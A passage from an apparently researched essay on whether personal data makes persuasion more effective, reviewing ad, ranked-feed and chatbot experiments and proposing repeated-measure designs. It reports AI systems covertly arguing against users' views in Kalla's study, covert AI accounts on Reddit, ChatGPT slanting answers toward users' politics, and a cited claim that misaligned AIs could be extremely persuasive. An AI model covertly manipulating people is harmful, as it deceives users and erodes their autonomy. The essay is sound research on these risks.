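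The value of tracking data is therefore compatible with the ceiling reading, which concerns tailoring. It also indirectly lends some support to the weak-model reading, because feedback from real purchases helped Meta predict who would respond, and a persuader with similar feedback might learn which arguments suit which people. The personality ads are more direct evidence, since they used different messages and measured purchases and installs. They beat the best single ad by 11% in one experiment and showed no gain in another, but their profiles were based on only one Like per person. None of these experiments used the richest advertising data to choose among different arguments for the same product.

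Much of a platform's advantage comes from having many products to offer. It can show a tent to one person and a pram to another, and people differ enormously in which they want. Online shops do the same when they recommend products. Wernerfelt and colleagues cite field experiments by Sun and colleagues, by Korganbekova and Zuber, and by Lei and colleagues that restricted the data used for shopping recommendations or search suggestions. All found economically meaningful effects. In the formula r × s × E(K), a shop has a large s and a large K even if no argument works better on one customer than on another.

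A campaign that wants everyone to support the same policy can change the argument it gives its opponents but not the policy. It will therefore gain as much from personal data as a shop choosing which products to advertise only if people differ as much in which arguments persuade them as in what they want to buy.

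## Social media feeds ranked for engagement

The platforms that place those advertisements also use personal data to rank the posts around them. Facebook has done this for well over a decade, so ranked feeds are probably the longest-running form of personalization that most people have encountered. A platform can have years of data about one person and new feedback every day, far more than any persuader in the laboratory experiments had. If rich data were enough to change minds, ranked feeds should strongly affect what people think.

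### How a feed ranks posts

Platforms differ in the details, but most ranked feeds work in roughly the same way:

1. When someone opens the app, the platform collects candidate posts. Some come from accounts that the person follows and, on many platforms, others come from strangers.
2. A model uses the person's past behavior to predict how likely they are to react to each post. It makes a separate prediction for each kind of reaction, such as liking, replying, sharing or watching to the end.
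3. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, which reflects how much it values that reaction, and adds up the results to give the post a score.
4. The feed shows the highest-scoring posts first, after adjustments such as moving down posts from sources that the platform distrusts.
5. The platform records what the person does and uses it to improve the next predictions.

The weights can change which post ranks first even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose someone has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it. For an angry political post, the chances are 5% and 4%. If a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10, the photo scores 0.30 and the political post 0.45, so the political post comes first. If a reply counts for only 3, the photo comes first, with 0.23 to the political post's 0.17. Platforms usually choose such metrics for profit.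 Facebook at first optimized for clicks, likes, comments and time spent, and later changed its metrics, according to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*.

Feeds ranked for engagement rely on predictions of actions, such as replies, rather than opinions. A platform can record within seconds whether someone replied to a post about immigration, but the reply doesn't show whether the post changed their view.

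A chronological feed shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows, without predicting which ones they will engage with. Researchers have therefore used it as the main comparison for ranked feeds.

### Three months without ranking

The largest such experiment ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Andrew Guess and colleagues, a team of academics and Meta employees, published it in *Science* in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* More than 20,000 consenting users took part on each platform. From September 24 to December 23, a randomly chosen group had chronological feeds while the rest kept the usual ranked ones.

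People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms and more on TikTok, YouTube and other sites, according to Fortune (2023), so some of them had swapped one ranked feed for another. On Facebook, they saw 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content. Citing the study's supplement, solomonmg points out in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that they also saw more political posts from like-minded sources. Facebook's usual ranking therefore showed people fewer of these posts, the opposite of the "filter bubble" people fear.

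Political attitudes, knowledge and offline behavior did not detectably change. Reason's *Our News Feeds, Ourselves* (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that their findings "rule out even modest effects". Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* reports that in the Facebook experiments of that election, changing the feed for about six weeks had an effect of less than 0.03 standard deviations on affective polarization. Affective polarization is how much warmer people feel toward their own party than toward the other.

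Affective polarization in the United States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years, or a little under 0.03 a year, so the experiments are precise enough to rule out an effect much larger than one year's growth. But the whole gain from personal data in the UK conversations was also about 0.03 standard deviations. Although the outcomes differ and the comparison is loose, an effect that counts as negligible in research on feeds would be about as large as the gains in dispute here.

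The project has continued to produce null results. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes a new analysis in which removing posts from sources that repeatedly share falsehoods did not measurably shift beliefs. Most users had rarely seen such posts, so there was little to remove from their feeds.

The Instagram result is also dated. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, under pressure from TikTok. The experiment came before that change, so it provides little evidence about the feed people worry about now.

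### Emergency changes during the experiment

Guess and colleagues compared chronological feeds with Facebook's ordinary ranking, but Meta changed that ranking during part of the experiment. Around the election, it introduced 63 emergency or "break-glass" changes, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, estimated from a separate Meta dataset that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from November 3, 2020 to March 8, 2021.

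They argue that this could account for a considerable part of the difference Guess and colleagues found, where content from untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. A rough calculation suggests that it doesn't account for all of it. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is 59. Undoing a 24% drop raises that to 59 / 0.76, or about 78, which is still 22% below the chronological feed's share. The true correction is probably smaller, because the first 40 of the experiment's 90 days came before the drop. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently, so their figures aren't exactly comparable.

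The emergency changes may also have affected the results on attitudes. If Facebook's usual ranking makes people more hostile and the emergency version did so less, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild version of the ranked feed and understated the usual effect. Nobody outside Meta can estimate by how much, because the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes aren't public.

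The original researchers replied that their results always concerned the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that their overall conclusions stand. They also pointed to a passage in their paper about how changes to the algorithm might affect the interpretation of their results, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, which is compatible with the paper having a general caveat about algorithm changes. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

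The reply is a reasonable defense of the measurements. But it also restricts the null result to one version of one platform's ranking, which is a narrow basis for any claim about the limits of persuasion.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching a ranked feed on and of switching it off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's cooperation, and paid them to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, roughly three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so some switched ranking on, some switched it off, and others kept the feed they had.

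The table shows the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and kept it.

| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
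| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

Switching off had no significant effects. On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21), and switching off moved them by 0.02. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the second figure would have been about −0.12. Judging by the published P values, if the two effects were truly equal and opposite, chance would produce a mismatch this large less than 1% of the time. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization, which agrees with the result from Facebook and Instagram.

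Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what people did while ranking was on. The ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. People who switched to it started following some of the conservative activists they encountered. Once someone follows an account, its posts also appear in their chronological feed. By the end, the share of posts by conservatives was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched ranking on than in those of people who had not. People who switched ranking off still followed the accounts they had added while it was on, so they kept seeing the same activists.

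The explanation is plausible but not certain, because people had chosen their original feeds. Those who had turned ranking off before the study may have differed in ways that also made them respond more strongly. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but Gauthier and colleagues say they can't rule out differences in personality.

The experiment shows that a ranked feed can shift opinions in a few weeks, but it is much less clear that using data about each user helped. The ranked feed raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. That looks like a general tilt toward conservative posts, which a feed with no personal data could also have had. The effects on opinion seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly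 changed. As with Acronym's campaign, an experiment that pushes opinion in only one direction can't show whether the people who changed their minds are easier to persuade in general or only with conservative posts.

### Feeds reranked to reduce hostility

Other researchers have changed feeds aiming for a particular effect on attitudes. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

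In the summer of 2024, the extension left people's feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for a week. In one experiment with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random half. In another with 529 people, it added about 11 hostile posts a day to the treatment group's feeds. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised people's warmth toward the other party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale (0.2 to 4.1), and seeing more lowered it by 2.5 (0.2 to 4.8). *Science* published the study in 2025 with effects of the same size, about two points in each direction, according to Northeastern University. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalizing from these users, whose feeds were already full of politics during a heated election.

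Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X and to six months around the same election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives, most of them designed to reduce polarization. On average, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. They had no significant effects on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news.

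Six months of treatment did not produce a visibly larger effect than one week had, which is some evidence against the idea that a feed's small effects keep adding up. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones, so the treatment may have changed only a small part of what participants saw. The two experiments also changed different posts and measured polarization differently.

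### Videos that YouTube recommends

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested recommended videos instead of posts. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they captured and altered YouTube's recommendations to create so-called filter bubbles and rabbit holes. Participants watched videos on a website built for the study, then answered questions about policy. The recommendations substantially changed which videos people watched but had limited effects on their policy opinions.

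In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, people watched for an average of 23 minutes, so their situation was closer to the UK conversations than to years on YouTube. Someone who watched two slanted videos and then left the study could not subscribe to a channel and keep seeing it, the process that seems to have mattered on X. The researchers acknowledge that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size. Their result is good evidence against rapid radicalization by recommendations but weak evidence about anything slower.

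### A chronological feed is also personal

A chronological feed is also personalized, because it consists of posts from accounts the person chose. Moving someone from a ranked feed to a chronological one replaces the platform's choices with the person's own. None of these experiments had a generic baseline, which would show everyone the same posts, such as the most popular ones in the country that day.

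Two of the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested offer the closest comparison between personalized and uniform ranking. One added news that matched each person's interests and reduced affective polarization by 0.044 standard deviations. The other used the same rule for everyone, moving constructive posts up and toxic ones down, and reduced it by 0.042. Using personal data had no obvious advantage, but the two rankings also showed people very different material.

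The null result from Facebook and Instagram, however precise, measures how much one kind of ranking affected attitudes over a few months, not the gain from personalization. A ceiling might still explain a small effect, but there are other explanations, and the evidence supports some of them better than others.

### Attention and persuasion

A platform that ranks posts for engagement is not trying to move anyone toward a chosen view, which is the best-supported reason not to infer a limit on persuasion from the weak effects of feeds. Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings about the other party without a detectable change in how often they visited X or reposted or liked posts. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. Stray and colleagues found that their rankings reduced polarization and increased time spent on X by about 20 seconds a day, though time on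 Facebook and Reddit fell. A post's engagement appears to be largely separate from its effect on attitudes.

The formula r × s × E(K) shows how much this could matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that a platform's predictions correlate at 0.8 with how strongly a post engages a particular person, and that engagement correlates at only 0.1 with how far the post moves that person toward some view. If the predictions predict persuasion only through engagement, r is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08, and picking the best of 100 posts gains 0.2 times s. If the platform could predict persuasion as well as it predicts engagement, it would gain ten times as much from the same posts, or 2.0 times s.

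The experiment on X showed that ranking for engagement is neither harmless nor neutral. It can also change how people see others without changing what they do. In an eight-week experiment on Bluesky with 2,000 Americans, an engagement-based feed showed about 37% more political content and moral outrage than a chronological feed before the 2024 election, and nearly 80% more after it. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party but did not post, like or share differently. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users how individual tweets made them feel. Compared with tweets from a chronological feed, tweets picked by the engagement algorithm left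 users with a better opinion of their own side and a worse one of the other. Such reactions may not last. Piccardi and colleagues found changes in anger and sadness while people were scrolling but none in the survey afterwards.

A feed also differs from a chatbot in that it selects posts rather than writing them. In principle this limits how persuasive it can be, since the ideal argument for a particular person may not have been written. None of these experiments tested that limit, and it may be weaker than it sounds. Millions of people write posts, so a feed probably has more varied material to choose from than the UK reward model, which chose among 12 similar replies. Writers also learn which posts a feed ranks highly and write more like them. Experiments on a few thousand users can't detect that effect, because everyone else keeps writing for the old ranking.

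### Opposite effects and past exposure

As with campaign advertisements, an average near zero could result from large effects in opposite directions. The Facebook and Instagram feeds could have made some people more hostile and others less. But if they had pushed Democrats to the left and Republicans to the right, as people commonly worry, the average would have risen, because affective polarization measures each person's feelings relative to their own party and would have increased in both groups.

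Opposite effects on different groups of users could be hidden in the average, but there is little direct evidence of this and it has not been tested well. On X, one group moved and the other barely changed, so the effects were unequal but not opposite. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences between groups of users, but they could have missed large ones. Their estimate of 2.1 degrees has a standard error of about 1, so a comparison between two equal halves of the sample has a standard error of about 2. Even if one party had moved by 4.2 degrees and the other not at all, the experiment would have had only slightly better than even odds of finding a significant difference.

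Better evidence supports the idea that a few weeks without ranking can't undo the effects of years with it. The asymmetry on X is what we would expect if ranking lastingly changes whom people follow. Gauthier and colleagues also point to experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, losing access to both the ranking and the accounts they followed. Leaving in 2018 reduced political polarization. Leaving during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect didn't meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

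Past exposure can't be the whole explanation for the null result. Most of the people in the reranking experiments had presumably used ranked feeds for years, and their attitudes still shifted when the researchers changed which posts they saw. Replacing Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed reduced uncivil posts but added political and untrustworthy ones, and the effects of these changes may have offset one another.

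## Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested sustained persuasion in an eight-week experiment with 3,160 people. Most persuaders in the laboratory experiments had only a few minutes to argue for a chosen opinion, and ranked feeds reach people for years but don't argue for one.

Kalla assigned the participants at random to three groups:

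- One group's chatbot covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
- A second group used an unmodified chatbot.
- A third group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert argument had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

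With about 1,050 people in each group, the difference between two groups should have a standard error of about 0.044 standard deviations, so a 95% interval for the covert effect would run roughly from −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for people's starting views might narrow it to between −0.02 and 0.09. Both intervals include zero and are well below 0.36.

Eight weeks with the same chatbot did not produce a large effect. This is the most direct evidence so far against one version of the weak-model reading, which holds that laboratory effects are small because the contact is short, and that they would add up over weeks. But duration was only one of several differences between the covert arguments and the open conversation.

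### Exposure, concealment and fading

People in the third group had to discuss the policy, while people in the first heard arguments about it only if it came up, and a single economic policy may seldom come up for most people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and participants averaged 5.3 minutes. At that rate, eight weeks of use would total about five hours. If the policy took up 1% of that time, it would get three minutes, a third of the length of the average persuasive conversation in the UK study.

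The covert effect was about 9% of the open one. One user in eleven may have fully discussed the policy and changed their views as much as people did in the open conversation, while the rest never raised the subject. In that case, the experiment mainly measured how often people talk to chatbots about economic policy. Alternatively, everyone may have heard some covert arguments and changed their views about a tenth as much, which would be much stronger evidence that covert argument is weak.

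Concealment probably also reduced the effect. In the e-book experiment, a chatbot that covertly tried to sell sponsored books achieved only about 40% of the increase over neutral descriptions that an openly persuasive one did. The effects of the earlier covert arguments would also have had weeks to fade. If they faded as quickly as those of the UK conversations, and the arguments were spread evenly over the eight weeks, a little under half of the total effect would have remained at the end.

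These two discounts are rough, and choosing a book is very different from changing one's mind about a policy. But together the discounts would reduce an effect of 0.36 to about 0.07. If half of the users had one such conversation each, the overall effect would be about the measured 0.034.

Kalla's unmodified chatbot is not a neutral baseline either, because if the policy came up, it probably also gave people some arguments about it. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations with five language models and looked for 40 persuasive techniques in the replies. Even without instructions to persuade, the models used at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of popular Reddit comments on the same questions. The count includes ordinary logical argument, so it doesn't show that the models were pushing people toward anything.

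### What the chatbot knew

The covert chatbot needed to know at least each user's existing view of the policy to choose which side to argue. Comparing the three groups doesn't show whether knowing more about users would have helped, so the experiment provides no estimate of the gain from personalization.

Such a gain would be very hard to measure with covert arguments this weak. If personal data increased the effect by half, the gain would be 0.017 standard deviations. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 54,000 people in each group, or about 20,000 if their starting views strongly predicted their final ones.

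Long contact can help a persuader by allowing more attempts and by revealing more about the person. Kalla's experiment is evidence about the first, although the number of attempts depended on the users. Testing the second would require a chatbot that used what it learned each week to choose better arguments the next.

### Four weekly conversations on one topic

In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), researchers released conversations between language models and 770 Italian adults, who each took part once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. Each person talked to the same model every week, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about the same topic: climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. The model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the person's arguments and never let them change the subject.

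After ten turns, participants rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a related charity. The paper introduces the data but doesn't estimate how far opinions moved. Later analyses can test whether reported changes grow or shrink over the four weeks, but the study had no control group, so they can't show how much of the change the AI caused. The models were told only to criticize the person's reasoning and had no fixed position to defend.

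The data are better suited to studying general persuadability than tailoring. If the same people report changing their minds every week, that would suggest a stable difference in how easily people are persuaded, which is the a_i in the four-part split. Carrillo and colleagues also measured personality, trust in language models and enjoyment of thinking, so others can test whether these traits predict who reports the most change. But each participant discussed only one topic with one model, which makes it hard to tell whether someone responds unusually well to a particular kind of argument.

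The study recruited from a survey panel, and 2,644 people registered. Only 814 of them, fewer than a third, completed all four conversations, a total of 40 turns of argument, and 770 passed the quality checks. Those who finished may have been unusually interested in the topic or unusually willing to hear criticism.

### Attachment to a chatbot over a month

Repeated contact might make people easier to persuade by building trust. Research cited in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial of the companion app Replika, suggests that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular contact to form, far longer than a single-conversation experiment lasts.

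The largest of the recent trials found that participants grew more attached to the chatbots over a month, although the chatbots became less appealing to them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warmer and more personal and others colder and more formal. Some participants discussed emotional topics, while others debated UK policy.

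In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. The researchers used participants' sadness when conversations ended as a sign of attachment. It rose by about 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with warmer versions. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People with warm versions also scored 2.7 points higher on reliance, a measure that includes acting on the chatbot's advice.

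The change most useful to a persuader may have been in how comfortable people were sharing personal information. Their comfort averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, well above the other measures of attachment. It was 4 points higher for emotional conversations than for political ones in the first week, and 9 points higher by the fourth. A chatbot that people confide in could therefore build a more detailed model of the user than one they use to discuss policy, although it would have fewer natural openings to argue about policy.

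Strong attachment was uncommon in the ChatGPT trial. After one week, participants' average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT were more dependent at the end, but participants chose how long to talk, so dependence may have caused the heavier use.

Neither trial measured persuasion toward a chosen view. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) comes somewhat closer. In its month-long study, an AI helped people recognize fake news, and their rate of agreement with it in conversation rose from 20.9% at the start to 28.5% in the fourth week, with most of the increase in the first two weeks. People may have come to trust the AI more or learned that it was usually right. If Kalla's participants also came to trust their chatbot, its covert arguments were still not powerful.

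### ChatGPT's memory before the midterms

Commercial chatbots already build models of their users from past conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), tested whether ChatGPT's memory of its users changes what it tells them about politics. In the last four days before the 2026 midterm elections, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same questions from each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

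Two AI judges then rated the answers from −3 (favoring the Democratic side) to +3 (favoring the Republican side), without being told which ones drew on memory. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party. The researchers had never shown ChatGPT the participants' answers about their politics, so it had apparently adapted to information from earlier conversations. The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasized. ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

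The slant is small, roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale, and the results are preliminary. The comparison may also miss some of the adaptation, because a model can often still see a user's name and approximate location with memory off.

The audit measured ChatGPT's answers rather than changes in people's views, so its 0.10 can't be compared with Kalla's 0.034. The direction of the slant matters more here, because ChatGPT's answers moved toward what users already believed, whereas Kalla's covert chatbot argued against it. A user model that helps a chatbot give agreeable answers might help keep people coming back, but it may be little help in finding an argument that changes their minds.

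### The argument from attention

Several researchers now think that attention, rather than persuasive skill, is the main limit on AI persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone to listen the difficult part. The psychologist David Rand calls getting people to listen a high bar in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The researchers who ran the UK conversations made a similar point about their own results, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*. Long conversations full of information persuade best, but they may also be the hardest to get people to have.

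*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) uses a distinction from political science, older than chatbots, between receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure acceptance among people who have agreed to receive the message. Simon cites the paper's estimates that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign spends $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is modest even though generating the text costs almost nothing.

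Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer to pay attention, and he suspects that many don't hold their views strongly. He finds very few effects outside the laboratory. In the 2026 midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations gained traction with real audiences.

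The election result is weak evidence because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and because an advertisement made with AI is very different from a conversation with one. Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more relevant. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of those it targeted replied. *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 that summarizes a *Science* news feature, gives an even lower figure, with only 73 of 8,000 people willing to talk politics with an AI.

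But between 10% and 20% of those who replied to the campaign's texts stayed engaged for at least an hour, which is more than six times as long as the average conversation in the UK study. They made up only two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

AI can also persuade outside a study when people have asked for an argument. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, notes that the Zurich researchers' covert Reddit accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing people's views. The researchers didn't have to win anyone's attention there. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects elsewhere, and puts current AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the broad sense.

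More powerful systems might not need people to agree to a conversation. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that such systems could influence a person's friends, allies and social media feed, and that people might be unable to avoid them. That would remove the limit Simon and Tadepalli describe, but the prediction is about systems that would control far more of what people see than any in these experiments did.

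### Using personal data to win attention

Linch's definition of persuasion includes capturing attention and building relationships, and a good model of the user might help most with these. The laboratory experiments could not have detected that benefit, because everyone in the treatment groups received the message.

Suppose a campaign for higher local taxes has one message that opens with bus fares and another that opens with school meals. Iris reads anything about buses and ignores anything about schools, while Jon does the reverse. Either message would move either of them by 5 points if they read it. In a laboratory where both have to read, every effect is 5 points and tailoring gains nothing. Outside it, a message that someone ignores has no effect:

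| Person | Bus message | School message |
|---|---|---|
| Iris | 5 | 0 |
| Jon | 0 | 5 |

Sending either message to both Iris and Jon now gives an average of 2.5 points, while sending each the right one gives 5. The person-by-message variation is large even though they respond to the arguments identically. So the ceiling reading could be right about arguments but wrong about messages people are free to ignore.

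The campaign that texted voters shows how much getting people's attention could matter. Suppose it texts 1,000 people, 17 reply, and each person who replies moves by 13.9 points, the AI's average effect in the contest with the debaters. That estimate is generous, since people who answer political texts may already have firm views. The table compares two ways of using personal data. The doubled reply rate it uses is invented.

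| Use of personal data | People who reply | Effect on each | Total points moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 13.9 | 236 |
| Choosing better arguments, as in the UK study | 17 | 14.3 | 244 |
| Doubling the reply rate | 34 | 13.9 | 473 |

Doubling the reply rate adds about 30 times as much as improving the arguments does. Even so, the total effect is less than half a point per voter targeted, so lack of attention would still severely limit the effect unless the reply rate rose much further.

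Social media provides the best evidence that personal data can hold attention. When Facebook and Instagram users switched from ranked to chronological feeds, they spent much less time on the platforms. But a feed can show people whatever they like, while a campaign has to lead them back to its cause. Someone who opens a message about buses, for example, may stop reading when it turns to taxes.

Kalla's chatbot already had people's attention, but it waited for them to bring up the policy. A chatbot with a good user model could look for chances to raise it. If someone asked for help with a weekly food budget, it could mention what a tariff does to grocery prices. That would increase exposure without forcing anyone into a debate, though users might notice the pattern and leave. The experiment can't show how well this would work because its chatbot never raised the subject.

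There is less support for the idea that personal data build trust. In the month-long UK trial, warmth increased attachment even though everyone assigned to a given version of the model got the same level of it. Giving the model a memory of earlier chats did not make it more engaging or likeable. A moderately warm version was more appealing than a very warm one. A persuader could make a model warm, but not too warm, without knowing anything about the person.

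## Experiments that could separate the two readings

A small gain from personalization can mean that the persuader knows too little about each person (a low r) or that people differ little in what persuades them (a low s). An experiment can separate these explanations by measuring s without a user model, or by improving the user model and checking whether the gain grows. Few persuasion studies have done either, but medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades.

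### Repeated trials on the same people

Doctors who want to match drugs to patients need to know whether patients differ in which drug works for them. Stephen Senn (2018) argues in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* that ordinary trials can't show this. In one of his examples, 50% of people with a headache are pain-free two hours after taking a placebo, compared with 60% of those who take paracetamol. Paracetamol may work every time for 60% of people, or 60% of the time for everyone. Trying to find out who benefits makes sense only in the first case, but a trial that treats each person once gives the same result in both.

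Senn also describes a real trial in which 71 patients took two different doses of the same drug. Eight improved on the lower dose but not on the higher one. Drugs rarely work like that, so most likely the patients' condition varied between occasions. If the trial had compared two different drugs, the researchers might have concluded that those eight patients needed the one they improved on.

Senn proposes giving each patient the same treatments more than once. In *Mastering variation* (2014), he imagines patients who compare a blood pressure drug with a placebo and then repeat the comparison. If patients differ consistently in how they respond to the drug, those who benefited most the first time will tend to benefit most the second time. Trying each treatment only once is not enough. As *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* explains, a patient may have done better on one drug only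 because of the season or normal day-to-day variation.

The PHYSIC researchers carried out such a trial in Sweden, reported in *Heterogeneity in blood pressure response to 4 antihypertensive drugs* (2023). They assigned 280 patients to take four kinds of drug in random order and to repeat two of them, usually for about eight weeks at a time. The patients differed consistently in which drug worked best, and giving each patient the right one could lower systolic blood pressure by a further 4.4 mm Hg on average. The researchers could estimate this benefit of perfect personalization without a genetic test or patient profile to predict which drug would suit each patient.

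A persuasion researcher could do the same with five types of message, such as statistics, personal stories, expert opinion, moral appeals and evidence of what other people think. Each participant would first rate their views on 40 issues. Over several weeks, they would read one message on each issue and rate their view on that issue again after reading it. The researcher would assign message types to issues at random, using each type eight times per participant.

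The researcher would take each participant's change of view after reading a message and subtract the average change that message produced in other readers, then subtract the participant's own average across all the messages. This removes the message's general quality and the participant's general persuadability, leaving how well each type of message suits that participant, plus noise. The researcher would then split the issues in half and check whether the type that worked best on a participant in one half also worked best in the other.

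The two halves should be correlated if the weak-model reading is right, and almost unrelated if the ceiling reading is right. The table assumes that answers vary by 16 points around the value predicted from a person's starting view, as they did in the UK conversations. The third column gives the number of participants needed for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

| s, in points | Correlation between halves | Participants needed | Gain from a perfect user model |
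|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 8,300 | 1.2 points |
| 2 | 0.06 | 570 | 2.3 points |
| 3 | 0.12 | 130 | 3.5 points |

If s were 3 points, a modest experiment would probably detect it. An s of 1 point would be much harder to detect, but even a perfect user model choosing among five types could gain little from it. Averaging the results over many ways of dividing the issues would reduce these numbers somewhat.

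The closest experiments so far are about shopping. Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion*, had 179 students rate science-fiction novels presented with different selling points, such as an expert's recommendation or high sales. Claims of popularity raised ratings on average, but their estimated effect was negative for 41% of the students. Kaptein and Eckles think this share is an overestimate, partly because moods and other passing influences could affect the estimates. So in a second experiment, 70 students rated books in three sessions about a week apart, and much of the variation in effects persisted. Personality measures explained only a small part of it.

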